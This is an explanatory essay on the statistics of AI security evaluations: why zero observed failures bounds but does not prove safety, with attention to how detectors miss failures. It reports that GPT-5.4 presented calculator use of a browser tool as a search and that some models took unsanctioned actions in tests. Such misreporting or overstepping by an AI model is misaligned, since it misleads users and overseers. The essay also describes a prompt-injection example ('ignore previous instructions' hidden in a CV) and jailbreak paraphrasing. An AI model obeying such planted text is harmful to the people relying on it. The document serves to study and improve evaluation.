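# Why a clean evaluation result does not establish that a system is secure

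## What is a clean evaluation result, and how does it differ from a claim of security?

A security evaluation is a deliberate attempt to break a system under controlled conditions, so that its owner can find weaknesses before an attacker does. The evaluators run a set of attacks and count how many succeed. The result is clean if none do. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before it deploys a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

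"The system is secure" is a much larger claim than "the evaluation found no successful attacks." How much larger depends on which attacks the evaluators tried, how often they tried them, whether successful attacks were detected, and which version and configuration of the system they tested.

Much of the recent evidence concerns language models and AI agents. An agent is a program that takes in information from its surroundings and acts on it, with some independence, toward a goal set by somebody else. It is usually a language model connected to tools such as a mailbox, a browser or a command line. Two kinds of attack appear often in this evidence. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the restrictions on a model's output. Prompt injection is possible because developers put their own instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt, with no firm boundary between them in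 the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is called indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no direct access to the recruiter's system.

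### The parts of an evaluation

The system under test is the model, agent, program or device that the evaluators attack, together with everything attached to it during the test. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) counts bribery and blackmail of staff among the attacks on a computer system, since attackers deal with its human owners as well as its machines. An evaluation that draws the system's boundary around the software alone does not test for these attacks.

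A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the main kinds of access in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. An attacker with query access can send prompts to the model. An attacker with resource control can alter documents or web pages that the model will read, which indirect prompt injection requires. An attacker with model control can change the model's parameters, for instance by retraining a model whose weights are public. Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system, from full knowledge of the weights to almost nothing. A clean result against people typing into a chat window does not show whether the system would withstand someone who can edit the pages an agent browses.

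The test corpus is the finite set of attacks or inputs that the evaluators run. The detector decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a rule, a pattern scanner, a trained classifier, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. This can be hard to decide when the system is an agent. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing agent applications, points out that an agent's statement that it has disclosed private information does not establish a leak. The evidence must show that protected information reached someone with no right to it.

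The declared configuration is the stated version, settings, tools, permissions, safeguards and assumptions under which the evaluators obtained their result. Certificates under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, likewise apply to a product in a particular configuration. The last element is the pass rule, which turns the detector's flags into a verdict. The rule may require zero flagged successes, or it may allow an attack success rate (the share of attempts that the detector counts as successful) of up to, say, 1%. Under the second kind of rule, a system can pass even if the detector flagged some successful attacks, so a passing result is not necessarily a clean one.

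Kaur argues that a model's failure rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for provoking failures, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. Changing any of the last four can change the rate even when the model stays the same.

### Finitely many events against a universal claim

Suppose the evaluators run n trials. For trial i, let D(i) equal 1 if the detector flags a success and 0 if it does not. A clean result is the statement

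D(1) = D(2) = … = D(n) = 0.

This concerns n events, all in the past, and anyone with the logs can check it. Now let A be the set of all attacks open to an attacker within the threat model, and let S(a) equal 1 if attack a can ever succeed and 0 if it cannot. The claim that the system is secure is

S(a) = 0 for every a in A.

The second line follows from the first only if the result for the attacks tried holds for everything in A, and what the detector flagged matches what really happened.

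In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) made the classic argument that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". His example was a circuit in a machine at his university that multiplied two 27-bit integers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. Each took some tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

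The same asymmetry holds for security. One successful attack, an a with S(a) = 1, refutes the universal claim no matter how many attacks failed before it. Even a million failed attacks do not prove the claim, because the next one may work. The exception is when the set A is small enough to test completely. A lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 combinations, and a tester can try them all. Dijkstra's multiplier also had a finite number of inputs, but too many to test. Attacks written in ordinary language cannot all be tested because, as David C notes, an attacker can rephrase an injected instruction in infinitely many ways.

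Dijkstra was writing about the case where the tester treats the mechanism as a black box. His remedy was to look inside and reason from the program's structure. Proofs of security properties do something similar, but Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, stresses that every such proof starts from assumptions about what an attacker can and cannot do. If an attacker can do something the proof assumed was impossible, the proof gives no protection against it.

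The problem is harder because people who ask whether a system is secure want to know about the future, with no end date. Herley mentions having used a six-character lower-case password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Those fifteen years do not show that the password is secure. Herley's main point, though, is that no number of quiet years can refute the claim that it is insecure, since the break-in may still be to come. Someone who dismisses every clean result with "it could still be insecure" says very little about the system being evaluated, because the same remark applies to every untested part of every system.

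*Guarantees in Security* (2024) takes a more constructive view, drawing on Karl Popper's philosophy of science and Imre Lakatos's philosophy of mathematics. It argues that claims of security should develop through counterexamples, as theories and theorems do. On this view, a clean result means that a claim has survived one round of attempts to refute it. How strongly the result supports the claim depends on how thorough those attempts were. It can be fairly strong evidence against common failures, and confidence bounds quantify how strong.

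### An attacker chooses the input

For ordinary reliability, a very low average failure rate is often enough, even without a universal guarantee. Littlewood and colleagues describe a fault as a subset of all the inputs a system could ever receive. The system fails when it receives an input in that subset. If the inputs come from normal use, the fault's importance depends on how often normal use triggers it, and a fault that is almost never triggered may do no harm during the machine's life.

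If a system mishandled one request in a million, a tester who sent 10,000 random requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing the failure even once, and ordinary users would rarely meet it. An attacker who discovered the bad request could send it every time and, if it worked reliably, would see a 100% failure rate from the same system. In *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, the security writer Bruce Schneier illustrates the contrast with two computers. A reliable program has to cope with Murphy's computer, where things go wrong at random, while a secure one has to cope with Satan's, where an intelligent adversary makes things fail in the worst way at the worst time, over and over.

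Kaur states the point in general form. Test inputs come from a distribution Q, and the inputs the system meets in deployment come from a distribution P. The system's failures may all lie in a region that has almost no probability under Q but nearly all the probability under P. Without an assumption that links Q to P, a clean result on inputs from Q therefore places no upper limit on the failure rate under P.

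Attackers also learn. Littlewood and colleagues describe attackers who abandon approaches that no longer look promising and invent new ones that neither they nor the system's owner had imagined at the start. Even a failed attempt can be useful, because someone who has ruled out half the possible passwords can sell that knowledge to the next attacker. Once a vulnerability has allowed one breach, many more may follow with little extra effort. For these reasons, Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring security by the effort an attacker must spend before a breach, where reliability engineers would use time. They were tentative about how far security differs from reliability. Unforeseen inputs also arise naturally, and the two kinds of surprise may look much alike to the owner.

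A defender can test far more than an attacker and still be unlikely to find the bug the attacker finds. Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard*, imagines a large product with 1,000,000 bugs, each of which turns up on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours can expect to find one bug. A defender who tests 10,000 times as long, for 10,000,000 hours, finds 100,000 bugs by Anderson's count, which leaves only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. At the stated rates, however, the defender finds about 10,000 bugs, and the chance is about 1%. Anderson allows that only a small share of bugs may matter for security and that one repair can sometimes remove thousands together, so the figures are an illustration, not an estimate for any real product.

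### From a weakness to a recorded finding

An evaluation records a weakness only if three conditions hold. The corpus must contain an attack that can exploit the weakness, the attack must succeed in the tested configuration within the trials that the evaluators run, and the detector must flag the success. If any condition fails, the record looks the same as if the weakness did not exist.

An attack can be listed in the test corpus and still never reach the system. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The benchmark's harness, the program that runs the tests, placed the malicious text in the agent's environment only when a free-text "data source" field matched one of four fixed strings. Otherwise it placed nothing and gave no error or warning, so the agent appeared to resist an attack it had never received.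 *GreyZone* recommends that evaluators separate such runs from genuine failures of the attack, because an undelivered attack or a timeout is no evidence of resistance. A positive control, a case the evaluators already know to be vulnerable, can reveal this kind of fault, because a clean result on that case means something is wrong with the test.

A clean result can depend on chance and on how the test is configured. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that an agent given the same task may behave safely in one run and unsafely in the next. Yet benchmarks typically report a single run or an average. An attack that works one time in twenty will fail in 95% of single trials. An attack that needs the agent to send email cannot succeed in a test where the agent has no mailbox.

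At the third step, the detector may miss a successful attack. Its recall is the share of successful attacks that it catches. Detectors also count some failed attacks as successes. The audit in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* found that the benchmark scored an agent as compromised whenever it used the tool the attacker was targeting, even if the user's own task required that tool and the agent had ignored the attack.

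An invented example shows how the losses add up. Suppose a system has 100 distinct weaknesses.

| Step | Weaknesses that get this far | Lost at this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present in the system | 100 | – |
| The corpus covers them | 40 | 60 |
| An attack triggers them in the trials run | 30 | 10 |
| The detector flags them | 24 | 6 |

The corpus covers 40% of the 100 weaknesses, the trials trigger 75% of those, and the detector catches 80% of the weaknesses triggered. No single step looks disastrous, but the shares multiply (0.40 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.24), so the evaluators record 24 findings and leave 76 weaknesses unrecorded.

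Now suppose the developer repairs all 24 weaknesses and the evaluators run the same corpus again. The system has improved. If the other attacks fail as they did the first time, the result is clean, but 76 weaknesses remain. The evaluators would not find the 60 that the corpus does not cover, however often they repeated the test.

A system that starts with far fewer weaknesses can get a clean result on the first attempt. If it has five, and each independently has the same 24% chance of being recorded, the chance that none is recorded is 0.76^5, or about 25%. About one such system in four would therefore show no failures, even though an attacker needs only one of the five weaknesses. Assuming independence is generous to the evaluation, because weaknesses of the same kind tend to escape the same tests. If all five belong to a family of attacks that the corpus leaves out, the result will be clean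 every time.

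## How much is ruled out when no failure appears in n trials?

Suppose that the detector catches every failure and that the trials are independent, each with the same probability p of failing. (A detector that misses some failures would loosen all the bounds that follow.) One trial comes out clean with probability 1 − p, so all n come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean result. The 95% upper confidence bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

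(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Kaur traces it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA.

AdvBench, a widely cited test set for language models, has 520 adversarial prompts. If a model passes all of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and passing all of those gives a bound of 0.14%, or about one in 701.

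At 95% confidence, the clean run on 520 prompts cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about 5,700 failures per million uses of the same kind. With 2,100 clean prompts, the upper bound is still about 1,400 per million. Lowering it to one per million would take about three million clean trials. Because these figures are upper bounds, the true rate may be lower, and could be zero.

The 95% describes how the method performs over many evaluations. If the true rate lies above the bound, a clean result has less than a 5% chance. The chance that the rate lies below the bound is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible high rates were before the test. The 95% level is a convention. At 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and the bound for 520 trials rises to 0.88%. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues,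 2026) uses the two-sided version of the exact formula, which would give 0.71% for 520 trials at 95% confidence.

A failure rate reported only as "0%" does not show how much the trials rule out. *Propensity Inference* (2026) tabulates how often several models took unsanctioned actions in a set of test environments. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, took none in 503 runs in one environment and none in 182 runs in another. The table lists both results as 0%, though the upper bounds are 0.59% and 1.6%. Because of rounding, it also lists 4 failures in 827 runs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 0%.

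### How often an unsafe system passes

The same formula gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate will produce a clean result, which Kaur calls the false-certification probability. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials has a 59.4% chance (0.999^520) of getting through 520 trials without a failure, and a 12.2% chance of getting through 2,100. Over 520 trials, the chance is only 0.5% for a system that fails once in 100 trials, but 94.9% for one that fails once in 10,000.

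To measure how far a clean result should change someone's mind, Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under "elevated risk" the failure rate is p_u, and under "acceptable risk" it is a lower rate p_s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a clean result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk:

Λ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n.

Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ gives the odds after the test. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 strongly favors the safer hypothesis. In most of Kaur's examples, p_s is half of p_u. With n = 520, a p_u of 1% and a p_s of 0.5%, Λ is about 0.073, so someone who began with even odds would put the chance of elevated risk at about 7% after the test. If both rates were ten times lower, Λ would be 0.77 and that chance would be about 44%.

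The table gives the number of independent clean trials Kaur calculates for each strength of claim, again with p_s set to half of p_u. The false-certification row depends only on p_u.

| Claim | p_u = 1% | p_u = 0.1% | p_u = 0.01% | p_u = 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odds shift toward safety by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| False certification below 5% | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
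| Odds shift by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds shift by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How far an evaluator's odds must shift depends on the stakes. A regulator who thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one should approve release only if the odds of elevated risk are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs a shift by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials if the worrying rate is 1% and more than 92,000 if it is 0.01%.

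Kaur uses these numbers to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. AdvBench is large enough for a clean result to raise the odds of safety tenfold when the worrying failure rate is 1%, which Kaur considers a stronger claim than current safety reports make. A clean result on its 520 prompts would be surprising if the system failed once in 100, so it is good evidence that the system fails less often than that. But Kaur assumes that an evaluator could run at most 100,000 independent trials, and finds that even then a clean result could not double the odds of safety when the worrying rate is one in 100,000. For failures that rare, Kaur recommends other kinds of evidence over a larger benchmark.

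Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the failure rate of one. If a developer cuts a model's failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. Two clean results on a benchmark of that size are poor grounds for calling the models equally safe.

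### Can a clean result outweigh an observed failure?

Kaur also states that when failures are common enough, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. In the example, with 520 prompts and a p_u of 1%, the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison is easy to misread because it suggests that the two results support opposite conclusions.

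They do not. For exactly one failure in n trials, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^(n − 1).

A system with a 1% failure rate would fail 5.2 times on average in 520 trials, and one with a 0.5% rate would fail 2.6 times. A single failure is fewer than either rate predicts, but it fits the lower rate better. The likelihood ratio of the 1% rate to the 0.5% rate is then about 0.15, so one failure favours the safer hypothesis by nearly 7 to 1. A clean result favours it by nearly 14 to 1, which is about 1.4 times as strong on a logarithmic scale (3.78 bits against 2.77).

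Kaur notes that a single failure can count toward safety at high enough rates. For 520 prompts and a halved failure rate, this happens when p_u is above about 0.27%. Below about 0.13%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. A clean result points the opposite way from a single failure and outweighs it only between those two rates. At 0.2%, for example, the clean result favours safety by 1.7 to 1, while a single failure favours elevated risk by 1.2 to 1. That range is narrow, and both results are weak evidence within it.

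This comparison is also only about rates. Kaur separates rates from the question of whether a system can produce a certain harmful output at all, which one reproducible failure settles.

### Related prompts

Benchmark authors often write a few dozen templates and generate many variants of each. If a model resists one variant, it will probably resist the next, so the second trial adds less information than the first. The standard correction is the design effect,

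1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. Dividing the nominal number of trials by the design effect gives the effective number. If ρ is 0, the prompts are as good as independent. If ρ is 1, each family counts as a single trial. Kaur gives the example of 25 prompts per family with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is then 3.4, which leaves about 29% of the nominal sample: 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

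Kaur warns against putting 153 into the exact formula and reporting the result as a corrected bound. The design effect describes how clustering inflates the variance of an average, but the exact interval assumes a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends computing the exact interval on the nominal count and adding a second bound from a model of the clustering itself, such as the beta-binomial, in which each family has its own failure rate.

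For 500 prompts with no failures, in 20 families of 25 with ρ = 0.1, treating the prompts as independent gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate. Putting the effective sample size of 147 into the exact formula gives 2.0%, and the beta-binomial model gives about 1.2%. Compared with the beta-binomial model, assuming independence halves the bound, while using the effective sample size makes it too high. Both corrections require the evaluator to know ρ. A run with no failures contains almost no information about ρ, so its value has to come from other runs or from a cautious guess.

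Sampling several responses to the same prompt raises a similar problem. Kaur discusses Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses per prompt, but the card doesn't give how many of the 1,640 responses were more harmful than the refusal, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive such a response.

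### From test inputs to real use

NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its guidance on statistical models for AI evaluation, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The confidence intervals for the wider population are larger because the benchmark's questions are only a sample from it. The rule of three bounds the failure rate across the wider population, provided that the test prompts are a fair sample of it. Many benchmarks come with no description of that population.

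Prompts in real use usually come from yet another population. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of adversarial prompts, with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the benchmarks had a textual similarity score of 0.18 with one another but only 0.057 with the real queries. However, those queries came from ordinary users, so the benchmarks could differ from them and still resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would settle the question.

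A number, c, can express how much deployment is assumed to differ from the test. Suppose that no set of inputs is more than c times as probable in deployment as in the test. This applies to the set of failing inputs, so the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 10, the bound of 0.57% becomes 5.7%. With c = 175, it passes 100% and rules out no failure rate. If users send a kind of input that the test could never have drawn, no value of c satisfies the assumption.

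Developers can make a link more credible by testing on recent real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes its reply and lets the new model answer instead. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model after release. This assumes that users will write to the new model much as they wrote to the old one, and that the simulation behaves like the real product. Unlike most linking assumptions, the developer can check these by measuring the same behaviours once the model is in use.

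According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", using a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. In a preregistered test, the method was no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue, though it did better on most of the behaviours whose rates had changed by half or more.

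This method also misses rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### Attackers do not draw at random

Even a perfect sample of ordinary traffic would be weak evidence of how a system handles someone who is looking for inputs that make it fail. Just rewording a request can help an attacker greatly. For *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful questions, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.02% with the original wording to 45% with the most harmful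 paraphrase.

An attacker can also repeat a prompt. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 1,000 refusals and then a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to five small models without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When it answered each question 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. An evaluation with one answer per question would have made these models look far safer than they are against an attacker who can repeat each question thousands of times.

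Attackers who learn from each reply also violate the assumption of independence. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* that when an attacker keeps revising a prompt, the chance of failure changes from one attempt to the next and standard estimators become invalid. They propose predicting how many attempts it takes to get the first unsafe response, which still makes sense when attempts depend on one another. For the same reason, Kaur counts an adaptive campaign as one trial, however many prompts it contains.

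### Estimating rates too low to sample

If each trial fails with probability p, direct sampling takes about 1/p trials on average to produce one failure. Rare-event methods need fewer trials because they test an altered version of the system in which failures are common, then use the results to estimate the original system's failure rate.

The best-known technique is importance sampling. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered model that fails more often. Each failure then counts in proportion to how probable that output is in the original model compared with the altered one. If x₁ to x_k are the sampled outputs, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

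(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × original(x_i)/altered(x_i).

Suppose the only harmful output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. Because the altered model produces it 1,000 times as often, each occurrence counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. In 100 samples from the altered model, the evaluator would expect ten occurrences, which gives an estimated failure rate for the original model of 10 × 0.001/100, or 1 in 10,000. The evaluator would need 10,000 samples from the original model to expect one occurrence.

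Angell and colleagues (April 2026) build the altered model by steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. Their comparison with direct sampling on the harmful questions also left out those for which 10,000 direct samples had produced no harmful answer. Leaving them out was reasonable because there was nothing to compare with, but the comparison therefore does not check the lowest rates they report.

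Importance sampling also relies on the altered model failing in the same ways as the original. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that if the altered model rarely produces a kind of failure that makes up much of the original's risk, most batches will contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low. Occasionally a batch will contain an example with an enormous weight, and the estimate will be far too high.

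Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz illustrate both errors and offer an alternative in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (October 2026). They study models that a developer has retrained to fail less often. In their main example, the model must write code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through how long the code takes to run, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand attempts usually contain no failure either before or after the retraining, so direct sampling at that scale cannot show whether the retraining helped.

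ALE reverses the retraining and then goes further in the same direction. For each possible next token, it subtracts the log-probability after retraining from the log-probability before, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the log-probability before retraining. Setting α to −1 gives the retrained model, and setting it to 0 gives the earlier one. Larger values make the failure more common. At α = 4.5, the failure appeared in 124 of 1,024 attempts. Reichherzer and colleagues use the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extrapolate in a straight line back to α = 0 and α = −1.

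They tested the method on 41 failure rates they had also measured directly. Thirty-seven of the estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurement, at rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Each batch took about 1,000 labelled outputs, plus roughly 2,000 unlabelled ones to choose a suitable α. The main assumption is that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line over the whole distance. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities of both versions of the model. All the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short pieces of code. On the more realistic programming tasks, the worst errors were an eightfold underestimate and a fivefold overestimate.

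Importance sampling did worse on some of those tasks. In one case, the amplified model's failures included none of the programs that had failed in direct sampling. The importance-sampling estimate was about 77 times too low, and the top of its 95% interval was a fiftieth of the directly measured rate. Reichherzer and colleagues note that such intervals cannot account for kinds of failure missing from the batch, so an evaluator without the direct measurements could not have detected the error.

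Yang and colleagues estimated much lower rates, though on small models. They trained altered versions of GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested them on more than 300 events whose true probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For the rarest events in their simplest setting, where the event was the appearance of particular tokens, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with training included. Its estimates were still imprecise. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. That may be good enough for deciding whether a risk is nearer one in a thousand or one in a billion.

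Nazeri and colleagues settle for a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to a given prompt, in return for certainty. They search for harmful outputs and add up the model's exact probabilities of producing them. If the judge of harm is right, the total cannot exceed the true probability, however poor the search. The method can therefore show that a model is at least that dangerous on the prompt, but not that it is safe.

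All these methods estimate how often a given prompt, or a small set of prompts, leads to failure. Other researchers vary the prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the chance of a rare outcome in stages of increasing severity. If a tenth of prompts produce long answers, a tenth of those produce very long ones, and a tenth of those produce extremely long ones, the chance of an extremely long answer is one in 1,000, but each stage only requires estimating a one-in-ten chance. They needed as few as 200 queries and no access to the model's internals, but the method requires a severity score that rises gradually toward the failure. Searching over prompts can also fail. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the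 rarest targets and returns an estimate of zero.

Eshra and colleagues generated artificial prompts using the vocabulary of a second language model, and the estimated probabilities changed substantially when they used a different model for this. They advise using the results to compare models under the same conditions, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

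## How many real failures does the detector miss?

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of failures that the detector flags. That bound applies to the rate of real failures only if the detector flags all of them, and few detectors do. In tests of a system's behavior, the detector is often a language model that judges whether each answer is harmful, or a classifier that looks for signs of hijacking in the log of an agent's actions. A confusion matrix sorts trials into four outcomes, according to whether the system failed and whether the detector flagged a failure.

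| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real failure | True positive | False negative |
| No failure | False positive | True negative |

Recall is the share of real failures (the table's top row) that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-failures (the bottom row) that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are real failures. An evaluator who checks only the flagged cases by hand can calculate precision but not recall, because the missed failures are all among the unflagged cases.

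Let p be the true failure rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Real failures make up a share p of the trials, and the detector flags r of them. The other trials make up 1 − p, and the detector flags f of those. Adding the two gives

observed rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to show that the same judge can give two equally safe systems different attack success rates.

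### Zero flags from an imperfect detector

With no flags in 520 trials, the observed rate is at most 0.57% at 95% confidence. The false positive term cannot be negative, so r × p is also at most 0.57%, and

upper bound on p = 0.57% / r.

With a perfect detector, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.57%. At 83.6% recall it rises to 0.69%, at 50% to 1.15%, and at 10% to 5.7%. At zero recall there is no bound, because the detector would have passed all 520 trials even if every one had been a failure.

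A moderate loss of recall therefore matters little, as long as the recall figure applies to the failures the system under test produces. Recall is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose 95% of the failures in a validation set are plain harmful answers, of which the detector catches 88%, and 5% are harmful answers in code, of which it catches none. Overall recall is 0.95 × 0.88, or 83.6%. If the system under test fails only in code, the detector's recall on that system is zero, and the 0.69% bound is wrong.

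### A benchmark that publishes its detector's errors

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel et al., 2026), from an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, reports error rates for its detector, which many benchmarks do not. The researchers tested eight models with public weights on 264 harmful prompts, 24 for each of 11 kinds of hazard. They used each prompt as written and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. Every test was one text prompt and one text answer, with no follow-up and no tools. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% with the original prompts to 18.65% with the jailbreaks.

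The detector is a group of language models that first checks for a refusal, then decodes any encoded text, and then scores whether the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives practical help. Measured against human labels, it judged 16.4% of unsafe answers safe and 37.9% of safe answers unsafe. Maple and colleagues tuned it to miss few unsafe answers, even though this meant flagging more safe ones.

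The denominators matter here. The 16.4% is a share of the unsafe answers, so recall is 83.6%. The 37.9% is a share of the safe answers, so it is the false positive rate. Putting both into the formula gives

observed rate = 0.836 × p + 0.379 × (1 − p),

which is 37.9% when no answer is unsafe and 83.6% when all of them are. No true rate can produce 18.65%, let alone 11.08%. Solving for p with the figure under attack gives a true rate of −42%.

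The results for single hazards show the conflict clearly. Eight models each answered 24 unmodified prompts about violent crime, giving 192 answers. The detector flagged three of them (1.56%). If all 192 had been safe, a false positive rate of 37.9% would have produced about 73 flags.

The detector's recall of 83.6% and false positive rate of 37.9% cannot both hold on the full benchmark. If recall stayed at 83.6%, the false positive rate under attack was at most 18.65%, and the true rate of unsafe answers was between zero and 22.3%. If the false positive rate stayed at 37.9%, recall was at most 18.65% and more than half of the answers were unsafe. The first case is much more plausible, but the published figures do not establish it.

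The error rates come from a different set of 859 human-labelled answers to jailbreak prompts, drawn from 15 seed prompts, 10 attacks and 12 systems. This set leaves out two of the benchmark's attacks and all answers to unmodified prompts. Nine reviewers labelled the first 40 answers and agreed well on whether each was unsafe (0.88), then one reviewer labelled the rest. Maple and colleagues do not give the number of unsafe answers among the 859, so readers cannot calculate a confidence interval for the 16.4%. They warn against treating the benchmark's absolute rates as precise and rely instead on comparisons between systems.

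Missed failures may also explain why three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand them, or that the detector may have been unable to decode disguised answers. They dropped one of their twelve attacks from the results because of a limitation in the detector.

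### Recall depends on what the judge is reading

The simplest way to judge a jailbreak is to search the answer for stock refusal phrases and count the attack as a success if there are none. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mei and colleagues in which this string matching gave one attack a success rate of zero on every model tested. Mei and colleagues' own judge put the same attack's success rate as high as 0.43. A reader who had only the string-matching scores would have seen a clean result for every model.

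The gap alone does not prove that the string matcher was wrong, since the second judge could have overcounted. But Mei and colleagues were concerned with overcounting and had documented how made-up content in answers leads common judges to report false successes, so many of the extra successes were probably genuine.

Changing the judge can also reverse a ranking. In another comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, attack success rates were 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a language model judge.

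A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how many failures it misses. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge labels 60% of the first system's answers as failures and 46% of the second's. Those figures imply that it catches 90% of the first system's failures and 76% of the second's, so clean runs of equal length would support different upper bounds on the two systems' failure rates. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that evaluators report a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

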